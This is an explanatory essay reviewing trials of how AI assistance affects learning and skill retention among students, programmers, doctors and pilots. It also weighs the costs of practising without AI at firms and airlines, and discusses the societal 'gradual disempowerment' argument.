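In a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025, high-school students practiced mathematics with the help of GPT-4. They did better than other students while they had it, but worse on later exams without it. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes articles written by AI, puts the exam loss at 17 percent. Another group used a version designed to guide students instead of simply answering. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026), reports that this version prevented part of the harm.

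Grace Liu and colleagues ran three shorter trials with American adults recruited online. About half the participants had a GPT-5-based assistant that already had the solution to every problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

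| Task | People analyzed | Solved without AI: had used AI / never had it | Skipped: had used AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In both fraction trials, the people with AI had solved more problems than the others until they lost it.

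The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone before giving anyone the assistant. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

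Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, but the people with AI had practiced less and may have been annoyed to lose a tool that did the work for them. Grace Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel harder by comparison, which would lead people to ask for more answers in a reinforcing loop. However, they tested people immediately after a session of 10 to 15 minutes, so they can't say whether the effect lasted even an hour. A trial by André Barcaui is better evidence of a lasting difference. Caosun and Aral report that students in the trial who studied with ChatGPT remembered significantly less 45 days later than those who studied without it.

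At the end of the second fraction trial, participants with the assistant reported how they had used it. The 61 percent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, close to the 77 percent solved by the comparison group, which had never had AI. Hints thus seem to have done no harm, but participants chose how to use the assistant. The other 12 percent said they had not used it, and they solved 89 percent. Since they had worked without help, as the comparison group had, they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. All these groups had done about equally well on the first test, but it consisted of only three easy problems.

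### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used before. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions to both tasks. All of the programmers then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50 percent for those who had used AI and 67 percent for the others. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when checking an AI's code.

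The programmers with AI gained little time in return. They took about 23 minutes on average and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be chance, although four programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task and nobody with AI did. Some spent much of the session writing questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in all. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

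| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check the code and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

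The seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as the programmers without AI and finished no later. They took 13 percent longer than the four who had the assistant write everything, so a manager used to the fastest time would see a small early loss of speed. The groups are small and the programmers chose their own methods, so the table can't show that someone who delegated the work and remembered little would have learned more by asking questions.

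Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools to do more harm, because an AI agent can write a whole program from a short instruction, whereas composing a question requires some thought about the problem. Earlier tools didn't always do harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners wrote more correct code with Codex, an early OpenAI code generator, and did as well as other beginners when they had to work without it. A week later they were slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

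### A tutor that few students opened

The most alarming result from a university comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Jing Liu, Tracy Sweet and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,379 University of Maryland undergraduates in courses taught by 30 instructors. The researchers randomly chose 15 instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses in the fall of 2025. The tutor was based on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that the instructors selected. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university's provost had asked for the study before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students.

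Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had access to the AI tutor, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Those students also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Homework scores didn't improve either, so the tutor produced no early gain to offset the later loss.

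But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40 percent of those opened it only once. If the tutor had harmed only its users, each would have had to lose about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37 standard deviations. A loss that large would drop an average student to the bottom 1 percent of the class, which isn't believable for a tool that many of them opened only once.

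Access could have hurt students who never used the tutor, for example if instructors changed their teaching or put less into the course website. With only 30 instructors, though, chance differences between them are at least as likely an explanation. Final grades are also a poor measure of unaided skill, because they usually depend on homework and projects as well as exams. The study provides little evidence about tutoring, as distinct from access, because only two instructors ended the term with the tool set to guide students toward an answer. The others kept the setting that gave answers directly or switched back to it.

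### Courses in which students learned more

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the company's randomized trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of its Gemini model designed to guide students. The trial included 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms. In half of the classrooms, teachers used the feature in about half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Mathematics results there rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classrooms. This average includes students who never used the AI, though 69 percent did. According to Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, students sought to understand something rather than just get an answer in more than 90 percent of conversations.

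Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That implies a typical year brings only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the comparison makes a moderate gain sound very large. Google was also testing its own product. Still, the classrooms were assigned at random, and students gained within eight weeks.

A larger trial, reported by Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, had a similar result. Instructors designed their own uses of AI for courses in statistics, data analysis and related subjects. Some built tutors that asked questions instead of answering them, and others had students interview simulated clients. The researchers randomly assigned courses to introduce their design immediately or a term later. They then compared each course's exam scores with its scores in earlier years,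 using only supervised exams to rule out help from AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the courses with AI, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59.

The instructors in Li and colleagues' study had volunteered and knew whether they were teaching with AI, so some of the gain may come from the care they put into redesigning their courses. The researchers also dropped ten courses whose exams would have allowed students to use AI, which was sensible, but they had not registered that rule in advance. Still, the analysis of exam scores included 4,768 students, which makes it much stronger evidence than the results for hint users in the fraction trial.

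Students in Sierra Leone and at the 19 universities did not have to get worse before they got better. This counts directly against the idea that protecting people's skill while they use AI must lower performance at first. Some of the extra work may have fallen on the instructors instead, who had to write, test and revise their tools. One had to give up because there was no time to make the AI accurate enough. Li and colleagues don't report how many hours the others spent. Similarly, a factory that hires extra people for improvement work keeps up its output but spends more.

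Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, reports on another randomized trial, in which teachers who used AI saved time but their students found classes less interesting and felt less motivated. A school that recorded only the teachers' hours would count this as a success.

Restricting AI doesn't always protect learning. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some also had an AI tutor but had to read on their own first, and some could use the tutor whenever they liked. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with free access outscored those with restricted access by 0.21. Unlike the volunteers doing fractions, these students had a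 reason to learn the material rather than just finish a task.

AI tutors that guide students without giving answers don't always produce large gains. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students practiced mathematics on the Khan Academy website with such a tutor. Scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as from Khan Academy practice without the AI. The tutor did no harm, but the practice alone may explain the whole gain.

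The classroom trials show that people can use AI and learn more without an early loss in learning. Learning is a school's main product, so a student who spends an hour working through hints gives up no output. A firm that gave its staff the same time to learn might still lose some output, because it also needs them to produce work in that hour.

### Doctors, pilots and programmers

The most direct evidence on people who already have a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study of Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to help them spot precancerous growths. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* reports that in examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths 28.4 percent of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time afterward.

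A drop of a fifth would be serious for patients if lost skill caused it, but nobody assigned doctors or patients to AI at random. If hospitals started using AI for the patients most likely to have growths, doctors would find fewer in the examinations done without it, even if they were as skilled as ever. Workloads or staff could also have changed in the same months. Comparing the doctors with their own earlier record accounts for lasting differences in ability between doctors, but not for changes over time. The doctors may also have become less attentive without losing the ability to recognize a growth, in which case they might recover quickly. The two percentages are consistent with all of these explanations, and they don't measure how well the doctors did with AI.

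Upol Ehsan and colleagues (2026) followed cancer specialists for longer. According to Caosun and Aral's summary, AI made the specialists more productive at first, but over a year their own judgment gradually dulled, which Ehsan and colleagues called "intuition rust". Among the studies of professionals, this is the closest match to better-before-worse, though Caosun and Aral do not report how much judgment the specialists lost or whether their results with AI suffered.

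Other professionals could no longer do what AI had let them do, but they didn't clearly lose any skill of their own. Shen and Tamkin cite research on consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not after it was taken away. A consultant who never knew how to program has no programming skill to lose. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on.

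Airlines faced the problem of skill loss from automation long before chatbots existed. *Cognitive Debt*, a short review paper, describes research on pilots whose skills eroded during automated flights, both in flying by hand and in following what the plane was doing. The paper cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the plane. The crash shows how much can depend on unaided skill in the few minutes when automation fails, but not how well the same pilots would have flown after careers with less automation.

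Research in aviation and medical monitoring also found that operators make errors while the automation is still running. Caosun and Aral report that operators follow its wrong advice and miss faults it doesn't flag, and that neither experience nor training reliably prevents this.

The effect of AI on programming skill may depend on who uses it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newcomers who reached one of these competitions, those whose practice had shifted most toward signs of AI use did better in contests without AI. Elite users may use AI to practice more effectively, while others use it to avoid practice. It is also possible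 that people who were already losing interest in programming both turned to AI and stopped improving.

### How people judge their own gains

People who lose skill by delegating to AI may not save time either. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested how AI affected the speed of experienced programmers working on their own software projects. According to *Cognitive Debt*, the programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed that it had made them 20 percent faster.

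METR's 2025 trial used AI from early that year, and AI has improved so much since that the slowdown is a poor guide to today's tools. The type of work probably matters too. In a trial published in 2023, programmers using still older AI finished about 56 percent faster than those without it, but they were writing new software rather than working on a large project they already knew. The METR programmers' mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is more relevant to the theory. Someone with that belief has no reason to go back to practicing, and would keep delegating even if it reduced both their output and their skill. Better AI may actually save time, but people could still overestimate how much.

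*Cognitive Debt* also describes a 2026 experiment in which people who used AI overestimated how well they had done, whatever their ability. Those who knew most about AI were the most overconfident. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, the university instructor rojasc reports a milder version of this in a single course, where one section could use AI all semester and another could not. The students with AI felt more efficient and more confident, but they did no better or worse on supervised exams. That they did no worse is a small piece of evidence against an automatic loss of skill.

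People are sometimes right about what they have learned. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers with AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they did score lower on the quiz. At the 19 universities, 16 times as many students said that the AI had improved their course as said it had made it worse, and exam scores did rise. Yet the universities' regular course evaluations showed no improvement. Users can be enthusiastic about AI whether or not they learn more with it, so a manager can't tell from a survey of satisfied users whether the firm is getting a real gain in learning.

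### From individuals to organizations

The evidence is growing quickly, but much of it still concerns individuals over short periods. In early 2026, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed more than 800 academic papers relevant to schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence on AI. In these studies, students did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work alone. Many of the experiments were brief and had adult participants. By November, AI Hub for Education had counted 52 such papers in an update, also titled *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026).

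The trials show that AI can raise people's performance while they have it and leave them doing worse just afterward, especially when they use it to get answers. They show equally well that this doesn't have to happen. The strongest results on each side come from different tools and learners, so they don't contradict each other and shouldn't be averaged into one effect of AI on skill.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why it is hard to tell whether whole organizations are losing skill. AI companies' usage data cover very large numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled studies can test what people learn, but only in small groups. The paper therefore doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

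An organization could also absorb some loss of individual skill, for example if a hospital kept a few doctors who regularly work without AI. For the capability trap to apply, the loss would have to reduce the organization's output or the quality of its work, and people would have to respond by delegating even more work to AI. The colonoscopy study covers at most the first part of that loop, a fall in unaided performance, and none of these studies followed an organization through the rest.

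## Measures that keep people practising, and how to judge them

Hospitals, banks and software firms are only beginning to decide how much work their staff should do without AI. Airlines have faced a similar decision about autopilots for decades.

### Hand-flying at airlines

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised professional crews to turn off the autopilot and fly by hand when the workload was low, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2013). The European regulator, EASA (2013), made a similar recommendation. Werfelman (2017) reported a second alert, in which the FAA urged airlines to encourage hand-flying both in training and on ordinary flights.

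The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps sometimes a whole flight. The captain decides when this is safe, considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. The rule of 20 percent unaided work that Park and colleagues simulated is such a quota, and its support comes from a model.

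This advice isn't binding, although US rules require airlines to train pilots to fly certain maneuvers by hand, such as flying without reliable airspeed readings. The FAA planned to survey 324 respondents to find out what airlines and other operators had done about the 2017 alert.

Hand-flying practice takes up training time in a simulator and somewhat reduces precision on an ordinary flight. A pilot who is out of practice will probably stray further from the ideal path than the autopilot would, and airlines can see this in the flight data they routinely analyze. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, asks airlines to tolerate this early loss of precision by accepting more variation from crews who are practicing, until they improve. It also asks them to dispel pilots' fear that hand-flying will lead to punishment. The group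 doesn't say how much variation is acceptable or for how long.

Passengers should eventually benefit, because a crew that can fly by hand is more likely to cope when the automation fails. The evidence for this is moderately good. At three large airlines, pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes of the total flight time on average. RASG-PA also describes an experiment in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach in a simulator without the usual automated guidance. Short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, made smaller errors than long-haul pilots. Once a long-haul pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 flying hours, recent practice seemed to matter more than total hours. But the pilots were not randomly assigned to short or long routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

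RASG-PA also cites a 2011 master's thesis reporting that flying skill returned to as much as 75 percent of proficiency after five minutes of practice. If this is right, brief practice can restore much of the skill, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects near the ground doesn't have five minutes to regain it.

Practice may also protect the wrong part of the skill. Park and colleagues cite research on airline pilots whose manual control of the aircraft had held up well but who had lost some of the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of the plane's situation. A few minutes of steering on each landing might do little to preserve that thinking.

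### Tests without the tool

The FAA wants airlines to regularly evaluate how well pilots fly by hand. It warns that pilots know many standard exercises so well that their results may not show their underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without guidance from the instruments or air traffic control.

A test takes working time, which the employer pays for, and it may reveal lost skills that good results with the tool had hidden. A worker who scores badly may then suffer a loss of reputation. According to the consultancy BCG, the software company Salesforce found that introducing new evaluations alongside new technology made staff anxious and distorted their performance. Salesforce kept its evaluation schedule unchanged and rewarded people for sharing what they knew. Managers at CNIL, France's data protection authority, assess how well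 employees challenge an AI's output. People need this skill when they work with AI, but an employee could have it and still be unable to do the work alone.

### Working hours without AI

BCG describes a large Indian bank that holds a session of case studies and design exercises without AI on the first Friday of every month. An American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly event in which teams spend three days building a working prototype without AI. Three days are a little over 1 percent of a working year, so the company gives up very little output. The event will probably do little to preserve skill, though, if skill depends on frequent practice as much as the pilots' results suggest.

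The half-joking campaign page No AI Fridays asks software teams to give up AI one day a week and lists one adopter, the web programming tool htmx. It argues that if the gains from AI are so large, a team can easily spare a day. If AI makes programmers 1.2 times as productive, five days with AI produce what used to take 6 days, while four days with AI and one without produce what used to take 5.8. If AI triples their output, the totals are 15 and 13 days. In both cases, the team gives up a fifth of its gain from AI and still produces well over what it did without AI.

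A manager may instead compare the team with a rival that uses AI all week. The first team is 3 percent behind its rival, and the second, which has better AI, is 13 percent behind. Better AI therefore makes the day without AI harder to defend, even though the team can more easily absorb the lost output.

Some companies offer mental exercise instead of practice at the job. Лубнина (2026), in *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников*, a Russian newspaper column, reports that the file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises and puzzles for its staff. Лубнина also writes that there is no convincing scientific evidence so far that constant AI use degrades the brain. A programmer who worries about finding errors would do better to practise finding them than to do puzzles, since people often fail to apply what they learn from one kind of problem to another.

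### Hiring and training juniors

A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their salaries immediately but may not notice their absence for years. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, points out that labor is one of the most visible costs in a company's accounts, while apprenticeship and institutional memory are hard to put on a dashboard. He cites Salesforce, which said AI had reduced some of its need to hire engineers and customer service staff.

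Other employers have announced plans to hire more beginners. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare said it aimed to hire up to 1,111 interns in 2026. In February 2026 IBM said it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, and its head of human resources argued that firms that cut junior recruitment would later run short of middle managers. These are plans, and hiring people doesn't guarantee that they will learn the work. Some juniors may spend the day forwarding an AI's answers, at the same cost to the employer as those who are becoming experts.

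BCG reports that junior staff at the oil company Shell must now define the problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis themselves before using AI to refine it. The first draft presumably takes longer. BCG says early results include better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress toward independent work. It gives no figures or comparison group, and it sells advice to companies like Shell, but the order of work is sensible. Tutors that give hints apply a similar idea, and in several trials students using them learned without doing worse at first.

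The employer pays for this training, but a trained junior can take her skill to a competitor, so the training may benefit the firm's rivals. Caosun and Aral cite older economic research in which firms train too little because workers keep part of the return.

Measures like these are still rare. In BCG's study of 70 senior executives, half said their organizations were already losing skills, but only one in ten companies had an organization-wide strategy or had started specific programs. BCG relied on the executives' opinions and did not test whether their staff had lost any skill.

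### What practice must be worth

In an example with invented numbers, a clinic's radiologists read 100 scans a day. They can read 10 an hour with AI and 6 an hour without it. To keep their skill, they start reading 20 of the daily scans without AI.

time with AI for every scan = 100 / 10 = 10 hours

time with 20 unaided scans = 80 / 10 + 20 / 6 = 11.3 hours

The practice takes an extra 80 minutes a day, or 13 percent more time. Over 250 working days this adds up to 333 hours. If an hour of a radiologist's time costs $150, the clinic pays $50,000 a year, or $2 for each of its 25,000 scans.

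One possible benefit of practice is faster work when the AI is down. Suppose radiologists who never practise slow to 4 unaided scans an hour. Without AI, a day's scans would take them 25 hours, while radiologists who had kept their skill would need 16.7. The AI would have to be down for about 35 days a year before the time saved equalled the time spent practising on all the other days. Few clinics would keep such an unreliable system, so outages alone can't justify the practice.

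Catching the AI's mistakes could be worth far more. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one scan out of 1,000, the clinic faces 25 a year. Suppose practiced radiologists catch 15 of them and unpracticed ones catch 10. Practice then prevents five errors a year, which covers its cost if each would have done at least $10,000 of harm. A missed cancer could easily do more. The same practice would not cover its cost in a job where the typical error costs $20 to fix.

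The unaided readings could themselves lead to missed findings. If the radiologist misses something that the AI would have caught in one of every 500 scans, the 5,000 unaided readings would add 10 missed findings a year, twice as many as the practice prevents. The clinic should therefore run the AI on those scans after she has recorded her opinion. Resolving disagreements would take some extra time, but the clinic would also get a regular record of how well she reads alone.

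Skill fades gradually, so the return comes late. Suppose prevented errors are worth nothing in the first year, $50,000 in the second and $100,000 in each later year. The clinic is $50,000 behind at the end of both the first and second years, breaks even at the end of the third, and gains $50,000 a year after that. The reading time never recovers. A day's scans will still take 11.3 hours in the tenth year, so a manager who looks only at hours would miss the savings from prevented errors.

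### How a good measure comes to look bad

The clinic's payroll shows the extra 80 minutes every day, but the clinic keeps no record of the skill they preserve. Most workplaces likewise count finished tasks and very rarely test what people could do without AI.

Practice looks even harder to justify when the clinic is compared with its neighbors. A clinic down the road that uses AI for every scan finishes in 10 hours. The first year falls within that clinic's grace period, when its radiologists still have nearly all the skill they built up before they had AI, so they catch as many of the AI's mistakes as the radiologists who keep practicing. At the first annual review, the second clinic will therefore be offering the same quality for less money.

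Later the practicing clinic does better, but only on the one scan in 1,000 where the AI is wrong. When an error is prevented, the patient gets the right treatment, and nobody can say whether the practice made the difference. Even if someone counted every mistake that went uncaught, the expected totals would be 10 a year at the practicing clinic and 15 at the other, and chance could easily hide that difference. In nearly one year out of five, the practicing clinic would do no better than the other.

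A manager who wants to keep the practice has to justify a known loss with an estimated benefit. She might be right, but the manager of a useless program could make the same argument.

### Telling an early loss from a failure

The strongest objection to the idea of worse-before-better is that people can use it to excuse any failing policy, since useless programs also begin with a loss. If a program's results are bad after one year, its sponsor can ask for another, and after two she can say that recovery takes longer in complex organizations. Some managers will believe this because they have put their time and reputation into the program.

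Researchers can make the same mistake with a theory. When PISA mathematics scores fell by less than their model predicted, Park and colleagues inferred that tools like calculators do little harm and called this "itself a validating prediction."

The objection is right about how people misuse the idea, but managers who abandoned every program that starts badly would abandon good ones too. They can answer the objection by deciding in advance what would count as failure.

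A clinic that reads 100 scans a day needs only one or two radiologists, which is too few for a comparison. Suppose it belongs to a hospital group with 40 radiologists who do similar work. Before the practice begins, the group could write down the following, again with invented numbers:

| What to fix in advance | The hospital group's decision |
|---|---|
| Depth of the loss | 11.3 hours per 100 scans, and never more than 12 |
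| Length of the loss | Total savings exceed total costs after three years |
| Early sign | Accuracy without AI on 200 stored scans with known diagnoses, tested at the start and every six months |
| Comparison group | 20 radiologists, chosen by lot, who use AI for every scan |
| Date to stop | After 18 months, unless the practicing group leads by at least 3 percentage points |

The early sign matters most, because skill should start to differ well before anyone can see a difference in patients' health. Without the comparison group, though, managers would probably misread it. The purpose of practice is to stop skill from falling, so its best result may be a flat line. Suppose both groups begin at 85 percent accuracy. The results after 18 months could then mean quite different things:

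| Practicing group | Comparison group | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | Practice preserved skill, so continue and check whether the skill is worth its cost |
| 85% | 85% | The skill did not need protecting, so stop |
| 80% | 80% | This amount or kind of practice does not work, so change it or stop |

A chart of the practising group alone would look the same in the first two cases. In the last two, the managers have no reason to wait longer.

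Larger groups also make the comparison more reliable. With 200 test scans, luck would typically move one radiologist's score by about 2.5 points, so her result is weak evidence. It would move the gap between two groups of 20 by only about 0.8 points, so a lead of 3 points is fairly convincing. Radiologists also differ in ability, so the group tests them all at the start and compares the changes in their scores.

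The hospital group can look for a second early sign by planting mistakes. BCG reports that some companies deliberately show trainees wrong answers from an AI to see how they respond. If the hospital group mixed 50 stored scans with wrong AI advice into each radiologist's training, each group would face 1,000 mistakes. Managers could then see within weeks whether practiced radiologists catch more of them, whereas learning this from real mistakes might take years. Radiologists may be more alert in training than in ordinary work, so the results would probably overstate how well both groups catch real mistakes.

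The managers should not stop just because the scans take 13 percent longer, since they, like BP's managers at Lima, knew to expect an early loss. But a rise to 12.5 hours would be more serious, because it would mean someone had misjudged how large the loss would be. Someone other than the program's sponsor should decide whether it has passed, and the group should grant extra time only if the early sign has appeared.

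An airline could turn the advice on hand-flying into a similar test. It would have to decide how much extra variation in flight data to accept and how many flights to allow for improvement, and then test the pilots in a simulator at the end. It would also have to choose at random which pilots to encourage. If pilots chose for themselves, the more confident ones would probably do most of the hand-flying, and their good results would be weak evidence that practice had helped.

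This kind of test can detect a failure to preserve skill much sooner than it can show that the skill was worth preserving. The hospital group would know after 18 months whether practice keeps radiologists accurate. It would take longer to learn whether practice saves $50,000 a year, because that depends on rare mistakes and on how good the AI becomes.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some skills aren't worth keeping once a machine does better. Chris Churchman, a partner at Goldman Sachs who runs the bank's digital platform for clients, gave examples in a podcast reported by Tilo (2026) in *Goldman Sachs partner unveils 'real danger' in working with AI*. He said that people had lost the ability to run hundreds of miles across the savannah and find their way back, and that bards could once recite entire books. Hardly anyone would pay employees to relearn either skill. Churchman nevertheless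 thinks that people should not hand over their reasoning to AI. He may be right, but people could have made the same argument about memory when printing arrived.

Aviation also gives the opposing view some support. RASG-PA calls it undeniable that new cockpit technology has reduced the rate of fatal accidents, though it also worries about pilots' manual skills. Passengers are safer in automated aircraft with somewhat rustier pilots than they were in older aircraft with better-practised pilots. An airline therefore has to ask what hand-flying adds to the safety of an automated aircraft, not just whether pilots have become worse at it.

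Better AI can also make a worthwhile practice program wasteful. Suppose the clinic's AI improves until it makes one serious mistake in 25,000 scans, or about one a year. If practiced radiologists still catch 60 percent of the mistakes and unpracticed ones 40 percent, practice now prevents about one error every five years. Preventing each error would have to be worth $250,000 to cover the program's cost, up from $10,000. The clinic should repeat this calculation, and the tests it relies on, whenever it changes its AI.

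An employer has more reason to preserve a skill if other skills depend on it. The FAA describes manual flight as the foundation for a pilot's other technical flying skills, so pilots who lose it could lose some of those skills too. Reading scans without AI may likewise be how radiologists learn to recognize cases the AI handles poorly. This is a guess, which the planted mistakes would help to test.

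The time it takes to regain a skill matters too. A firm can let people forget a spreadsheet program if they could relearn it in an afternoon. It should be more careful with a skill that takes ten years to learn, because the people who could teach it may have retired by the time anyone discovers the mistake. For such skills, keeping a few specialists in practice could be enough, and would cost far less than having everyone practise.

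### From firms to societies

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger of this kind for whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to take part. Firms needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and officials. If AI can do more and more of what people did, these institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each replacement can make sense to the firm or ministry that makes it, while people as a group lose influence and find it harder to prevent the next one.

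The structure resembles the capability trap, with a quick gain, a slow loss and a reinforcing loop. Rohde connects firms and societies more directly. He argues that managers see plausible work from an AI, conclude that it has replaced their staff's capability and hire fewer people. As many firms do this, young people have fewer ways into a profession, and power becomes more concentrated. Rohde synthesizes other research and presents no new data, so he explains how this could happen but doesn't show how far it has gone.

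Practice can keep the clinic from losing a skill, but it may not keep people from losing bargaining power, which is the danger in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A radiologist who reads 20 scans a day unaided will keep her skill, but if the hospital no longer needs it, she can't use it to win better pay or a say in how the hospital treats patients. Even if everyone in a society practised diligently, its institutions could still stop responding to them.

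A serious objection to the idea that lost work must mean lost power is that people don't need to be useful to have influence. Retired people live largely on what others produce, yet politicians court their votes. If citizens own the machines and keep the vote, they could be rich and powerful without working. But pensioners depend on courts, tax offices and elections that other people run. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that those institutions would change at the same time, and if they did, property and votes might protect people less than they do now.

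Another reply is that the main task is to build AI that does what its users want, because such an AI could warn a user that she was losing influence and help her keep it. The warning would help, but it would not remove the pressure to compete. The owner of a small firm could know exactly what her staff were losing and still delegate everything, because her customers would otherwise go to a cheaper rival. Rahmandad's simulated firms had the same problem when they competed for customers.

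A plant manager who believes in maintenance can order it and keep ordering it through a bad half-year, but nobody has that authority over a society. Whoever holds back loses out immediately, while everyone shares the benefit, including those who did not hold back. Governments could impose the same rule on all firms in a country, but they have rivals too. Rohde argues that when politicians treat AI as a matter of national advantage, restraint becomes harder even if AI's technical limits and social harms remain large.

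Aviation shows that coordination is sometimes possible. Every large American airline has to train its pilots in the required manual maneuvers, so none can undercut the others by skipping the training, and regulators in Europe and the Americas have given similar advice on hand-flying. Coordination is easier in aviation, however, because a plane crash is impossible to overlook, investigators can often establish what the crew did wrong, and an examiner can test a pilot in a simulator. Medicine and engineering have similar tests in their licensing exams. When a whole population gradually loses influence, there is no comparable event to investigate and no agreed way to test for the loss.

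The objection about excuses is also much stronger for societies. The hospital group can choose 20 radiologists by lot, but no government can assign countries by lot. A leader could ask people to accept a generation of losses in return for a gain that would come, if at all, long after the leader had left office. Nobody could name a comparison group or a believable date to stop. A government that wanted to protect people's skills would do better to start with a policy it can test. For example, it could require unaided practice at randomly chosen hospitals for two years and compare their doctors with doctors at other hospitals.
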